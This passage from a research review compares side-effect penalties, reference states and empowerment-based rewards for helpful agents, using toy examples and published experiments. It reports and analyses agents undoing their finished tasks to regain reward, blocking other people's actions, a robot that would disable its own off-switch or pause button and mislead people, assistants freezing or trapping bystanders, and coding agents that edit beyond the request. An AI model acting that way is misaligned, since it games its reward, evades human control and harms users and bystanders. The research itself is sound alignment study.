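Attainable utility gave the same results in the sushi and box worlds. Unreachability failed in the box world with every reference state because it didn't distinguish between the two ways of pushing the box. The reward for being able to return to the start had the same problem.

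In the vase world, comparing with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted didn't always lead it to put the vase back on the belt. When the reachability penalty counted only losses and used no discounting, the agent incurred no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because it could always reverse that action. It therefore had nothing to gain by putting the vase back.

The skipped-action state did best overall, but none of the three worlds tested how it handles harm that arrives some time after the action that caused it. Its weakness with such delayed harm led Krakovna and colleagues to recommend the never-acted state in 2020.

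### How a cap at the initial state rewards interference

An agent that considers other people's value can have the same incentive as the agent in the sushi restaurant. In an invented example, a dorm is about to move its only piano from Bob's floor to Ann's. The move will raise Ann's value from 5 points to 12 and lower Bob's from 10 to 6. A robot can effortlessly block the move by locking the piano's wheels. The last three columns show the sum of Ann's and Bob's values under different rules.

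| What the robot does | Ann | Bob | Two-sided | Capped at the initial state | Capped at the never-acted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the move happen | 12 | 6 | 18 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Blocks the move | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

The robot leaves the piano movers alone under the two-sided term, but locks the wheels if the term is capped at the initial state. With the cap, Ann counts as 5 whether or not the piano moves, because any gain above her starting level is ignored, while Bob's loss counts in full. Blocking the move therefore gains the robot 4 points (times the caring coefficient), although it lowers the combined value by 3. The robot would lock the wheels to prevent Bob's loss even if 100 people on Ann's floor each stood to gain 7 points.

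If the robot receives partial credit for gains, at a fraction k of each point, letting the move happen scores 7k − 4. The robot therefore stops blocking the move only when k is above 4/7. The rate of 1/4 that prevented wasteful help in an earlier example is too low here.

A cap at the never-acted state removes the incentive. Bob would have ended up at 6 anyway, so the robot gains nothing by keeping the piano on his floor, and it loses 7 points for depriving Ann. A cap at the skipped-action state has the same effect if the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the move.

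This example assumes that the initial values are what Ann and Bob could get with the piano where it stands. If the designer's value functions already account for the move, Ann starts at 12 and Bob at 6, and even a cap at the initial state gives the agent no reason to block the move. The incentive to block therefore comes from changes that happen while the agent is working and aren't included in the initial values.

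The two-sided term can also reward the robot for blocking such changes. If Ann's value rose only from 5 to 8, the move would lower the combined value from 15 to 14, and the robot would gain a point by blocking it. With a cap at the never-acted state, the robot would still gain nothing.

That restraint is less attractive if Ann is a burglar. The values could be the same, so the robot would get no reward for protecting Bob's piano. If the designer had included the burglar's value function, the robot would even lose 7 points for stopping the theft. A cap at the initial state would reward the robot for stopping the burglar, but for the same reason it rewards blocking the movers. Neither reference state contains information about who is entitled to the piano.

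### Why the baseline policy scores highest

Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2020 that comparing with the never-acted state removes interference incentives in worlds without chance events. They imagined a second agent that starts each future task from the never-acted state. The real agent receives its reward for the task only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is discounted over the larger number of steps, so the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′.

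Let s_T be the state the agent has reached after T steps, and s′_T the state that the baseline policy would have reached by then. The proof has four steps:

1. For each future task i, the agent's added reward at step T is proportional to min(Vᵢ(s_T), Vᵢ(s′_T)).
2. The smaller of two numbers is never above either of them, so this is at most Vᵢ(s′_T).
3. An agent that follows the baseline policy is itself in s′_T, so it gets exactly Vᵢ(s′_T) for every task.
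4. The weights on tasks and steps are never negative. Adding everything up therefore gives W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π, where π′ is the baseline policy.

No policy can earn more added reward than the baseline, which is exactly what it means for there to be no interference incentive.

The argument doesn't depend on whose value functions these are, or on whether they assume the best possible behaviour. It therefore extends to other people's value, although the papers on considerate rewards don't work this out. Suppose that at the end of its run the agent loses

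α · Σ P(V) · max(V(s′) − V(s), 0),

where α is the caring coefficient, s is the state the agent leaves behind and s′ is the never-acted state at the same moment. This penalty is never negative. If the agent follows the baseline policy, s and s′ are the same state and the penalty is zero, so no other policy can do better. This holds at any positive coefficient and even if the value functions are wrong. It also holds for policies that never finish, since avoiding a penalty of zero gains nothing.

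The result shows only that the baseline is one of the best policies for an agent without a task, and there are often others. A robot would lose nothing by sorting the shelves for everybody either, so it may or may not sort them. The agent also has to correctly predict the state that would have come about if it had never acted. If it doesn't know about the planned move, it will treat the movers as the cause of an avoidable loss to Bob and may still lock the wheels.

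Alamdari and colleagues (2022) used the initial state as the reference because it was one of the simplest options, and left other reference states to future work. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, but did not test the choice of reference state. They built grid worlds based on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. They added a penalty for side effects and a separate reward based on the agent's estimate of another person's situation.

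In a world with a person trapped in a vat, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. With both terms, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time. In a similar world with nobody to rescue, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of the vats whole. A one-sided penalty with a never-acted reference state would also give the agent no reason to rescue the person, who would have stayed in the vat anyway. But Tong and colleagues didn't test different reference states for the trapped person's value, so their results can't show which one works best for a considerate agent.

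### Undoing the task after the reward

The proof covers an agent without a task. Once an agent has a task, comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In the vase world, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. After saving it, the agent kept losing points because the vase was still intact. It had already collected its 50 points, so it put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

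The same can happen with other people's value. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for the act of giving Ann a theatre ticket that Bob would otherwise have received. The ticket is worth 8 points to Ann and 6 to Bob, and passing it from Ann to Bob afterwards takes the robot 1 point of effort. The caring coefficient is 1, and only losses count.

| What the robot does | Compared with the never-acted state | Compared with the skipped-action state |
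|---|---|---|
| Gives Ann the ticket and stops | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Gives Ann the ticket, then passes it to Bob | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 − 1 − 8 = −5 |

With the never-acted state, the robot gains 5 points by taking the ticket back from Ann. Neither Bob nor Ann is then worse off than if the robot had never acted, since Ann would never have had a ticket. With the skipped-action state, the robot loses points for each action that makes someone worse off, at the time it acts. It can't later recover the 6 points it lost for making Bob worse off, and it loses more points if it takes the ticket from Ann.

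A designer would have to change the considerate reward of 2022 before using the skipped-action state in this way. The reward includes its considerate term only at the end, so a single comparison there would cover only the robot's last action.

A two-sided term also prevents the reversal in this example, because Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss. Leaving the ticket with Ann scores 10 + 8 − 6 = 12, compared with 9 for passing it on.

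Krakovna and colleagues suggested changing the task reward instead. The designer could reward the robot for every state in which the task remains done, such as every state with an intact vase. In the ticket example, the designer could give the robot its 10 points only if Ann still has the ticket when the run ends. The robot would then lose the whole reward if it passed the ticket to Bob.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that follows from the task. If Bob's loss turned out to be 9 points, for example, a reward of 10 would still keep the ticket with Ann. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion. And if the agent keeps earning reward after finishing,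 it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Giving a single reward at the end of the run mostly avoids the last problem, but only for tasks that have an end.

Lindner and colleagues proposed separating the consequences of the task from its other effects. A causal model would show which states follow from reaching the goal, and the agent would have no incentive to reverse them. Bob has no ticket because Ann has it, so the robot should not try to change that. If the robot left a gate open on the way to Ann's room, it should still go back and close it. The proposal requires a causal model of the agent and its surroundings, and the researchers had no version for tasks without a distinct goal.

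### Harm that arrives later

Closing the gate is a kind of offsetting that people want, but comparing with the skipped-action state can remove the agent's reason to do it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

The simplest form of the skipped-action comparison misses this harm. The vase is still standing just after the agent opens the door. By the time it falls, the door is open in the reference state too, so the vase also falls there.

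Designers therefore usually compare two forecasts after each action: what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and what would happen if it had also skipped the latest action. The attainable utility method of Turner and colleagues compares the forecasts at a single later time, while the 2019 version of relative reachability gives some weight to every later step.

With a forecast, the agent loses points for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. But it loses them whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to do so. The same problem arises with the kitchen robot and the fridge. Suppose the robot's dish is worth 20 points, an open fridge will spoil food worth 12 points to the next cook, and closing the door takes 1 point of effort.

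| What the robot does | Compared with the never-acted state | Compared with the skipped-action state, with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks and closes the fridge | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 12 − 1 = 7 |
| Cooks and leaves it open | 20 − 12 = 8 | 20 − 12 = 8 |

Only the comparison with the never-acted state makes the robot close the fridge. If the dish were worth 10 points instead of 20, a robot that compares with the skipped-action state wouldn't cook, even though it could have cooked without harming anybody.

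The one-sided penalty is part of the problem. Closing the door saves the next cook 12 points, and a two-sided version would return those points to the robot. Penalizing any change would make things worse, because the robot would lose another 12 points for saving the food.

Lindner and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the forecast, which assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action. When an agent considers jumping, the forecast therefore leaves out its landing. The researchers suggested forecasting what the agent would actually do next, for example by using its current policy.

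### Halfway through a door

The same problem can hurt someone who is relying on the agent. Suppose a robot holds a heavy door for a person on crutches. Walking round to another entrance would take the person 10 points of effort, and going through the held door would take 2. If the robot lets go when the person is halfway through, the fall and its consequences amount to a loss of 15 points.

| State to compare with | Person's value there | Loss counted if the robot lets go |
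|---|---|---|
| Initial | −10 | 5 |
| Never-acted | −10 | 5 |
| Skipped-action | −15 | 0 |
| Robot keeps holding the door | −2 | 13 |

Letting go is the same as the robot's default of doing nothing, so the skipped-action comparison shows no difference. A forecast doesn't solve this, because the robot would lose 5 points earlier, for holding the door while the person stepped into the doorway, even if it then held the door to the end.

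Comparing with the initial state or the never-acted state counts part of the harm, but only because the fall leaves the person worse off than walking round would have. If the door only bruised them, and the whole trip amounted to a loss of 7, they would still be better off than without the robot, so neither comparison would count any loss. A robot could then stop helping at an awkward moment without penalty, as long as its help up to that point was worth more than the bruise.

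Comparing the outcome with the robot finishing what it started matches what the person could reasonably expect in both cases, and gives a loss of 13 for the fall and 5 for the bruise. Krakovna and colleagues tested three reference states, but not this one. To use it, the designer has to decide when help has begun and what would count as finishing it.

### Chance events

The no-interference proof also holds only in a world without chance. In the example of the visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten, different ways of comparing an outcome with the never-acted state reward different behaviour. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 point and a broken one 0. The robot can do nothing, guard the vase from the visitor, or guard it and then break it itself in one-ninth of the cases where the visitor would have left it alone.

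| How the designer compares | Does nothing | Guards the vase | Guards it, but sometimes breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the same chance events without the robot | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Compares averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draws separate chance events for the reference state | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The numbers are expected losses. If we replay the same events, the robot loses points only for breaking a vase that would have survived, which is the result Krakovna and colleagues wanted. Comparing averages instead of replaying the events misses that loss.

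Drawing chance events separately for the real and imagined worlds brings back the incentive to interfere. The visitor breaks the real vase 10% of the time, and the imagined vase is intact 90% of the time, so a robot that does nothing appears to have caused a loss 9% of the time. The robot can avoid this by guarding the vase. The algorithm in the 2020 paper draws the agent's states and the reference states separately, so the proof doesn't cover it in worlds with chance events.

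Replaying the same events may be impossible even in principle if small actions have large effects. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that in a chaotic environment, almost anything an agent does makes the world diverge from the one in which it did nothing. Suppose a robot crosses a lobby and changes who catches which lift, so that 50 people arrive a minute earlier and 50 a minute later. If a minute is worth a point to each of them, the gains and losses cancel under a two-sided term, but a one-sided penalty counts only the loss of 50 points, so the robot would stand still. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the robot to cross the lobby, the penalty may no longer be large enough to prevent real harm.

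As a remedy, they suggested comparing the probability of each outcome with and without the agent's actions, averaged over every disturbance that the agent didn't cause. Crossing the lobby would then count as harmless if it made nobody more likely to be late. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this. The drawback is the same as for comparing averages, because a robot that saves one vase and breaks another leaves the probabilities unchanged. A designer therefore has to choose between a comparison that is too sensitive to chance and one that can miss harm to particular people.

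### When people expect help

This leaves open what the baseline policy should be. Krakovna and colleagues take it to be whatever happens by default, whether or not that is safe. Lindner and colleagues wrote that it should be a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself.

The two views agree about a cleaning robot, which can usually stop without hurting anyone, but disagree about a self-driving car in traffic. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2019. On a winding road, the default outcome at any point is a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they saw no easy way to define such a baseline independently of the task.

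Handing control to a person would be a suitable baseline in some of these cases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can delegate to a human at every step, which is to compare the agent's results with those expected from an agent that always delegates. For the car, this baseline works only if someone in it is awake and able to drive.

The choice is harder when the agent has been helping for a long time. Suppose a robot has cooked a student's dinner every evening for a year. Without the robot, the student would have gone on cooking, which takes 12 steps. Having given away their pans, they now need 20. If the robot stops tonight without warning, the loss depends on the default:

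- Compared with the skipped-action state, the student loses nothing, because not cooking is what the robot does by default.
- Compared with the never-acted state, the student loses 8 steps, which is what they gave up by relying on the robot.
- Compared with a robot that keeps cooking, the student loses all 20.

A default of continued help protects people who have come to depend on the agent, but it turns every favour into an obligation. A robot that brings someone tea each morning would lose points on the first morning it didn't. A robot with a one-sided penalty would have a reason never to start if it could foresee this, since it would gain nothing from bringing the tea and might lose points later.

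Comparing with the never-acted state avoids that problem and still counts the harm of stopping abruptly. It also gives the robot a reason to warn the student. If a month's notice lets them replace their pans cheaply, they are back to about 12 steps when the robot stops, and the loss nearly disappears. But the robot has to predict what the student would have done during a year without it, which gets harder the longer it has been cooking.

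## Rewarding others' options instead of their value

The agent still gains or loses points according to how well others will do, whichever reference state the designer picks. The designer could instead reward it for what others are able to do, such as starting a task or reaching a place, whether or not they do it. A robot rewarded this way has no obvious reason to cook a student's dinner, because the student could already have cooked it.

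### Leaving the key within reach

Alamdari and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2022, alongside their rewards for value. It uses options, which in reinforcement learning are skills or tasks with their own policies. An option's initiation set contains the states in which someone can begin it. If the task is to collect a package from a locked mail room, the set contains the states in which the person can get the key. The considerate term becomes

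F(s′) = Σ P(I) · 1[s′ ∈ I],

where P(I) is the probability that the next person will attempt the option with initiation set I. The last factor is 1 if they can begin it in the final state s′ and 0 if they can't. F is therefore the probability that the next person can start what they came to do.

In the researchers' test, the acting agent fetches the only key to a mail room, collects a package and leaves the key in one of three storage places. It loses 1 point per step. Five other agents are equally likely to be the one who needs the key next. Three of the five can't enter every room.

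| Caring coefficient | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | 40% of the others |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | The common area, far away | 100% |

The break-even rule explains these choices. Leaving the key in Room 2 instead of Room 1 raises F by 0.4, which is worth less than half a step at a coefficient of 1 and two steps at a coefficient of 5. Choosing the common area over Room 2 adds another 0.2, which is worth one step at a coefficient of 5 and five steps at 25.

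A coefficient of 1 means something different here than it did for value. In the kitchens, it made the next cook's steps count as much as the agent's own, while in the mail room it makes someone's whole ability to collect a package worth one step of the agent's walk. The designer has to decide separately how many steps that ability is worth. Alamdari and colleagues suggest thinking of the coefficient as a budget, meaning the amount of negative reward the agent will accept to let someone carry out an option.

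### The oven again

Alamdari and colleagues ran their oven experiment only with rewards for value, but the formula shows what an options-based reward would do. The result depends on whether the cook's option includes turning the oven on. If it does, the cook can start the option in a cold kitchen, so F is 1 with or without preheating and the robot leaves the oven off at any coefficient. If the designer instead defines the option as putting cookies into a hot oven, F is 0 in a cold kitchen and 1 in a hot one. A robot that is certain the cook will bake then uses a step to preheat at any coefficient above 1.

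Pre-solving therefore returns if the designer divides cooking into short options, because chopping the onions for someone gives them the option to start frying. When the whole task is one option, the robot can lose points by doing the task for someone. If it cooks the student's dinner and uses up the ingredients, the student can no longer start cooking. Completing someone's crossword or tax form also leaves them nothing to start, even though they would have been glad to hand over the tax form.

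Rewarding the robot for others' options also gives it less reason to steer people. The robot gains nothing by swapping the fruit and the cake, because the student can still get either, and it loses points if it throws the cake away.

However, F ignores effort. A short cook can still start a meal when the salt is on the top shelf, so the robot has no reason to put it lower. Alamdari and colleagues' second formula includes effort by multiplying each option's 1 or 0 by V(s′), the value of attempting it. But preheating the oven raises that value by two steps, so the robot goes back to preheating it.

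The second formula has another problem when values are negative, as they were in the kitchens. A cook who can start a meal and needs 12 steps adds −12 times the caring coefficient to the robot's reward, while a cook who can't start adds 0, so the robot would gain by making the meal impossible. A designer could prevent this by adding a constant to V large enough that being able to start always has a positive value.

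The basic options-based reward is still two-sided, because the agent earns points for making new tasks possible. If the key was in Room 1 to begin with, moving it to the common area so that more people can use it is interference by the 2020 definition. Alamdari and colleagues noted that if the set of options includes only those available at the start, the reward encourages the agent to preserve other people's abilities. The reward then works much like a cap at the initial state, so it can also give the agent a reason to block changes that would have happened anyway.

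The designer also has to decide which options deserve protection. Alamdari and colleagues mention a deer that has the option of eating the vegetables in a garden. If the designer gives that option a negative weight, the agent might build a fence.

### Choice without a list of tasks

An options-based reward needs a list of the tasks people may attempt. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, did without one. They trained a helper to increase the choice of another agent, the leader, without telling it the leader's goal. They defined choice in three ways:

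- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of each state. It is highest when many states are equally likely.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state.

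The leader is noisily rational, meaning it usually takes the highest-value action but sometimes a worse one. The researchers trained the leader first, then kept its policy fixed while the helper learned.

Their argument for choice starts from a theorem that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more future states available. A helper that knows nothing about someone's goals is therefore likely to help by keeping that person's options open. The researchers acknowledged that this isn't guaranteed to help any particular person.

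Two small grid worlds show how the argument can fail. In the first, the leader had to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the dead end of a corridor, so the helper only had to stay out of the way.

A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choice acted correctly in both worlds. With a short horizon, the helper left the door shut when the discount factor was low and blocked the entrance to the corridor when it was high. The apple the leader wanted was in a dead end, where the leader would have few places to go next, so the helper scored better by keeping the leader out. A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time.

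The larger tests went better. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19% and 4%. A helper trained to increase the leader's choice eventually did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward.

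In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three chasers. The chasers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for the leader's immediate choice than when they received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggested this was because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a chaser catches it. In another test, a helper distributed three kinds of resources between two consumers, each of whom used only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, but only 7–8% of the time when it was trained on the choice measures, about the same as when it was trained on the consumers' own rewards.

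In the foraging and tag games, the researchers calculated choice directly from the leader's policy. A real helper would have to estimate that policy by watching the leader, and any errors in the estimate would affect the helper's reward.

### When a better option counts as less choice

Immediate choice has a flaw that didn't show up in these games. Suppose a noisily rational person chooses between two dinners, each worth 5 points to them. The probability of choosing a dinner is proportional to e raised to its value, so they choose each half the time, and their immediate choice is 1 bit.

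Suppose a helper could improve one dinner to 8 points. The person would choose it with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or about 95%, and the entropy would fall to about 0.28 bits. The person would get 7.9 points on average instead of 5, but the helper would lose 0.72 bits of reward. If one dinner was already worth 8, the helper would gain 0.72 bits by spoiling it until it was worth only 5. The helper would also get 1 bit if both dinners were worth nothing.

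Entropic choice has the same flaw, because it also depends on how often the person ends up in each state. Discrete choice avoids this flaw because it only counts the states the person can reach, and the person can reach two dinners in every case. But counting states is impractical in large or continuous worlds, which is partly why Franzmeyer and colleagues used entropy.

In the foraging game, the leader's choice and reward rose together because a cooperative partner gave it several good apples to choose from. Choice and reward conflict when help makes one option much better than the rest, as good advice often does.

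### Empowerment

Entropic choice also includes randomness that nobody controls. If a coin toss decides which of two rooms someone ends up in, their entropic choice is 1 bit, although they have chosen nothing. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, leaves this out. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state S:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

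H(S) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. Someone with four buttons that reliably open four different doors has 2 bits of empowerment. If a random door opens whichever button they press, they have none. Improving one of two dinners doesn't reduce empowerment, because the maximum doesn't depend on which dinner the person prefers.

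In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues considered rewarding an agent for its own empowerment. This reward would discourage irreversible side effects, but they objected that it would also give the agent a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, as in the sushi restaurant. The helper that blocked the dead end shows that a similar problem can arise when an agent maximizes someone else's choice.

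The second objection applies to a penalty for reducing empowerment below what it would have been under the baseline policy. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks. The agent can now reach states with sushi that it would otherwise have lost, but it can no longer reach states with an intact vase. Its empowerment may be unchanged, in which case it gets no penalty for the broken vase. For the same reason, a robot could replace a student's guitar with a drum kit and leave the student exactly as empowered as before. Relative reachability would detect the loss of the vase because it compares each state separately, so a gain in one can't offset a loss in another.

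Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used a person's estimated empowerment to reward an assistant in *AvE*. Alamdari and colleagues report that this sometimes worked better than inferring the person's goal and helping with that, but they warn that the measure may include things people have no interest in controlling. For example, a robot could raise someone's estimated empowerment by giving them a remote control for the lights in an empty building.

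Exact empowerment is hard to compute. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe two workarounds in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Du and colleagues measured how widely the final states vary when actions are random. Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell related examples from unrelated ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method of Du and colleagues in two grid worlds of their own, and the results depended heavily on how many steps ahead it looked. In one world, the helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 steps. In the other, it kept out of the leader's way only at horizons of 1 and 2, so 2 was the only one of the 12 horizons tested that worked in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that the method's estimate mixed the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

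### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham proposed measuring a person's power by how many goals they could achieve. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which dinner is ready. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for their mistakes. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where ζ is a number above 1, usually 2, that favours reliable outcomes. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, they have log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

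The robot needs to model how people would pursue each goal, but not which goal they have. Here too, improving one of two dinners changes nothing, because someone who wanted the other could still get it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a later version of the theory, which derives the formula from axioms. It also discounts goals that take longer to reach, and it treats preparation differently from pre-solving. For example, suppose a student could use the same ingredients for either of two dinners, each 12 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2, the student has about 0.65 bits of power.

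- If the robot chops vegetables that both recipes need, saving 4 steps, power rises to about 0.77 bits.
- If it cooks one of the dinners, that goal is complete but the other is out of reach, and power falls to 0.

The robot therefore has a reason to do work that serves many goals and to avoid finishing one task at the expense of the others. If the student had only one possible dinner, the robot would still gain by cooking it.

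Heitzig and Potham calculated that the robot would offer people a limited number of options. The best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β is the person's rationality and a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 items. A person would pick what they wanted from that menu only about 53% of the time, compared with 95% for a menu of two. The longer menu still scores higher because the extra goals outweigh the mistakes. A designer who disagreed with that tradeoff could raise ζ to 4, which would shorten the menu to about six items and raise the success rate to nearly 80%.

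The robot would also sometimes ask people to confirm their orders. In an example where a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the best policy is to ask once before acting. Maximizing empowerment gives a robot no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for human error.

The 2025 paper gives extra weight to the people with the least power when it adds up everyone's power. If everyone has 1 bit, the robot can't make up for taking one person's last choice by empowering one other person, however much that person gains. But at the recommended setting, the robot would score higher by taking one person's last choice if two others each went from 1 bit to more than 2 bits. With a stronger aversion to inequality, more people would have to gain.

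The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, but the 2025 paper includes one experiment. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot didn't know about. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They tested only one layout, in which opening the door obviously gave the person more places to go.

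Both papers acknowledge that the reward may have undesirable effects. The robot may withhold things that people could use to harm themselves, overriding their present choice to protect the choices they will have later. It may mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs help them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since the person would permanently lose its help, and might even disable a pause button that it expected people to use often.

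### When an assistant takes options from a bystander

Many of these measures assume that an assistant has one person to help and nobody else to obstruct. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds a bystander, a third agent that pursues its own goals in the same space while the assistant serves only the user.

The study measured effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state, given how the person actually behaves. Standard empowerment instead takes the maximum over all the ways the person could behave. The study added up effective empowerment over the run, with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments.

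The paper's theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander's resulting losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other behaviour, the bystander is disempowered overall. The theorem comes close to just adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often the losses will be larger. It does identify a likely cause, a narrow passage that the assistant can close to the user's advantage.

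To see how often disempowerment happens, Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. They generated 400 random layouts on 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. The user and bystander each took the shortest path to a goal and got a new goal when they reached it. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither assistant's reward included the bystander's empowerment.

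| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximizing empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only when they could move any box. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move boxes from anywhere, perhaps because it had more ways to help without getting in the way.

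The largest difference came from the ability to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that might get in the user's way, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander brought less benefit.

The causes varied across the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap between boxes and stayed in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user's goal never appeared there.

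The case of the trapped bystander shows how much the results depend on the reference assistant. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment. Leaving it there would not count as a loss if the reference assistant did nothing. The random assistant may also sometimes freeze the bystander, which would lower the standard in the last row of the table.

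The layouts weren't typical of shared spaces either. Three agents had to get around one another on 25 squares, and the generator was designed to place the user where boxes could trap them. The percentages show that disempowerment is easy to produce in such worlds, but not how often it would happen in an office or a kitchen. They are also percentages of layouts, so they don't measure how much the bystander lost in each one.

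Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's own reward fell significantly. The researchers gave both people equal weight and knew of no objective way to decide who should have priority. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

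## Too much help from present-day AI assistants

Developers train today's AI assistants largely on human approval and task success, without a considerate term. They often train a preference model to predict which answers people like and use its score as the reward. Approval resembles a considerate term in rewarding the assistant for what a person seems to gain. But people judge the answer in front of them, while a value function is meant to count everything that follows. Over-helping by these assistants therefore shows what a related incentive can do, but doesn't test the mechanism itself, because none of the studies below varied a caring coefficient or a reference state.

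### Coding agents that change more than necessary

An agent rewarded only for task success, like the robot that broke a vase while moving a box, has no reason to leave other things as they are. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it only for correct repairs. As training went on, the model repaired more programs correctly but also rewrote more of each one.

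Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put controlled faults into the solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest correct repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote code that had nothing wrong with it. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced the average excess change by about a third and raised the share of programs they repaired on the first attempt by 2.3 percentage points.

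It is harder to say what counts as too much help on larger jobs. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. The researchers undid one block of changes at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

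By this measure, about 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. Most of the agents' extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%) rather than code. The tests were often useful. They caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

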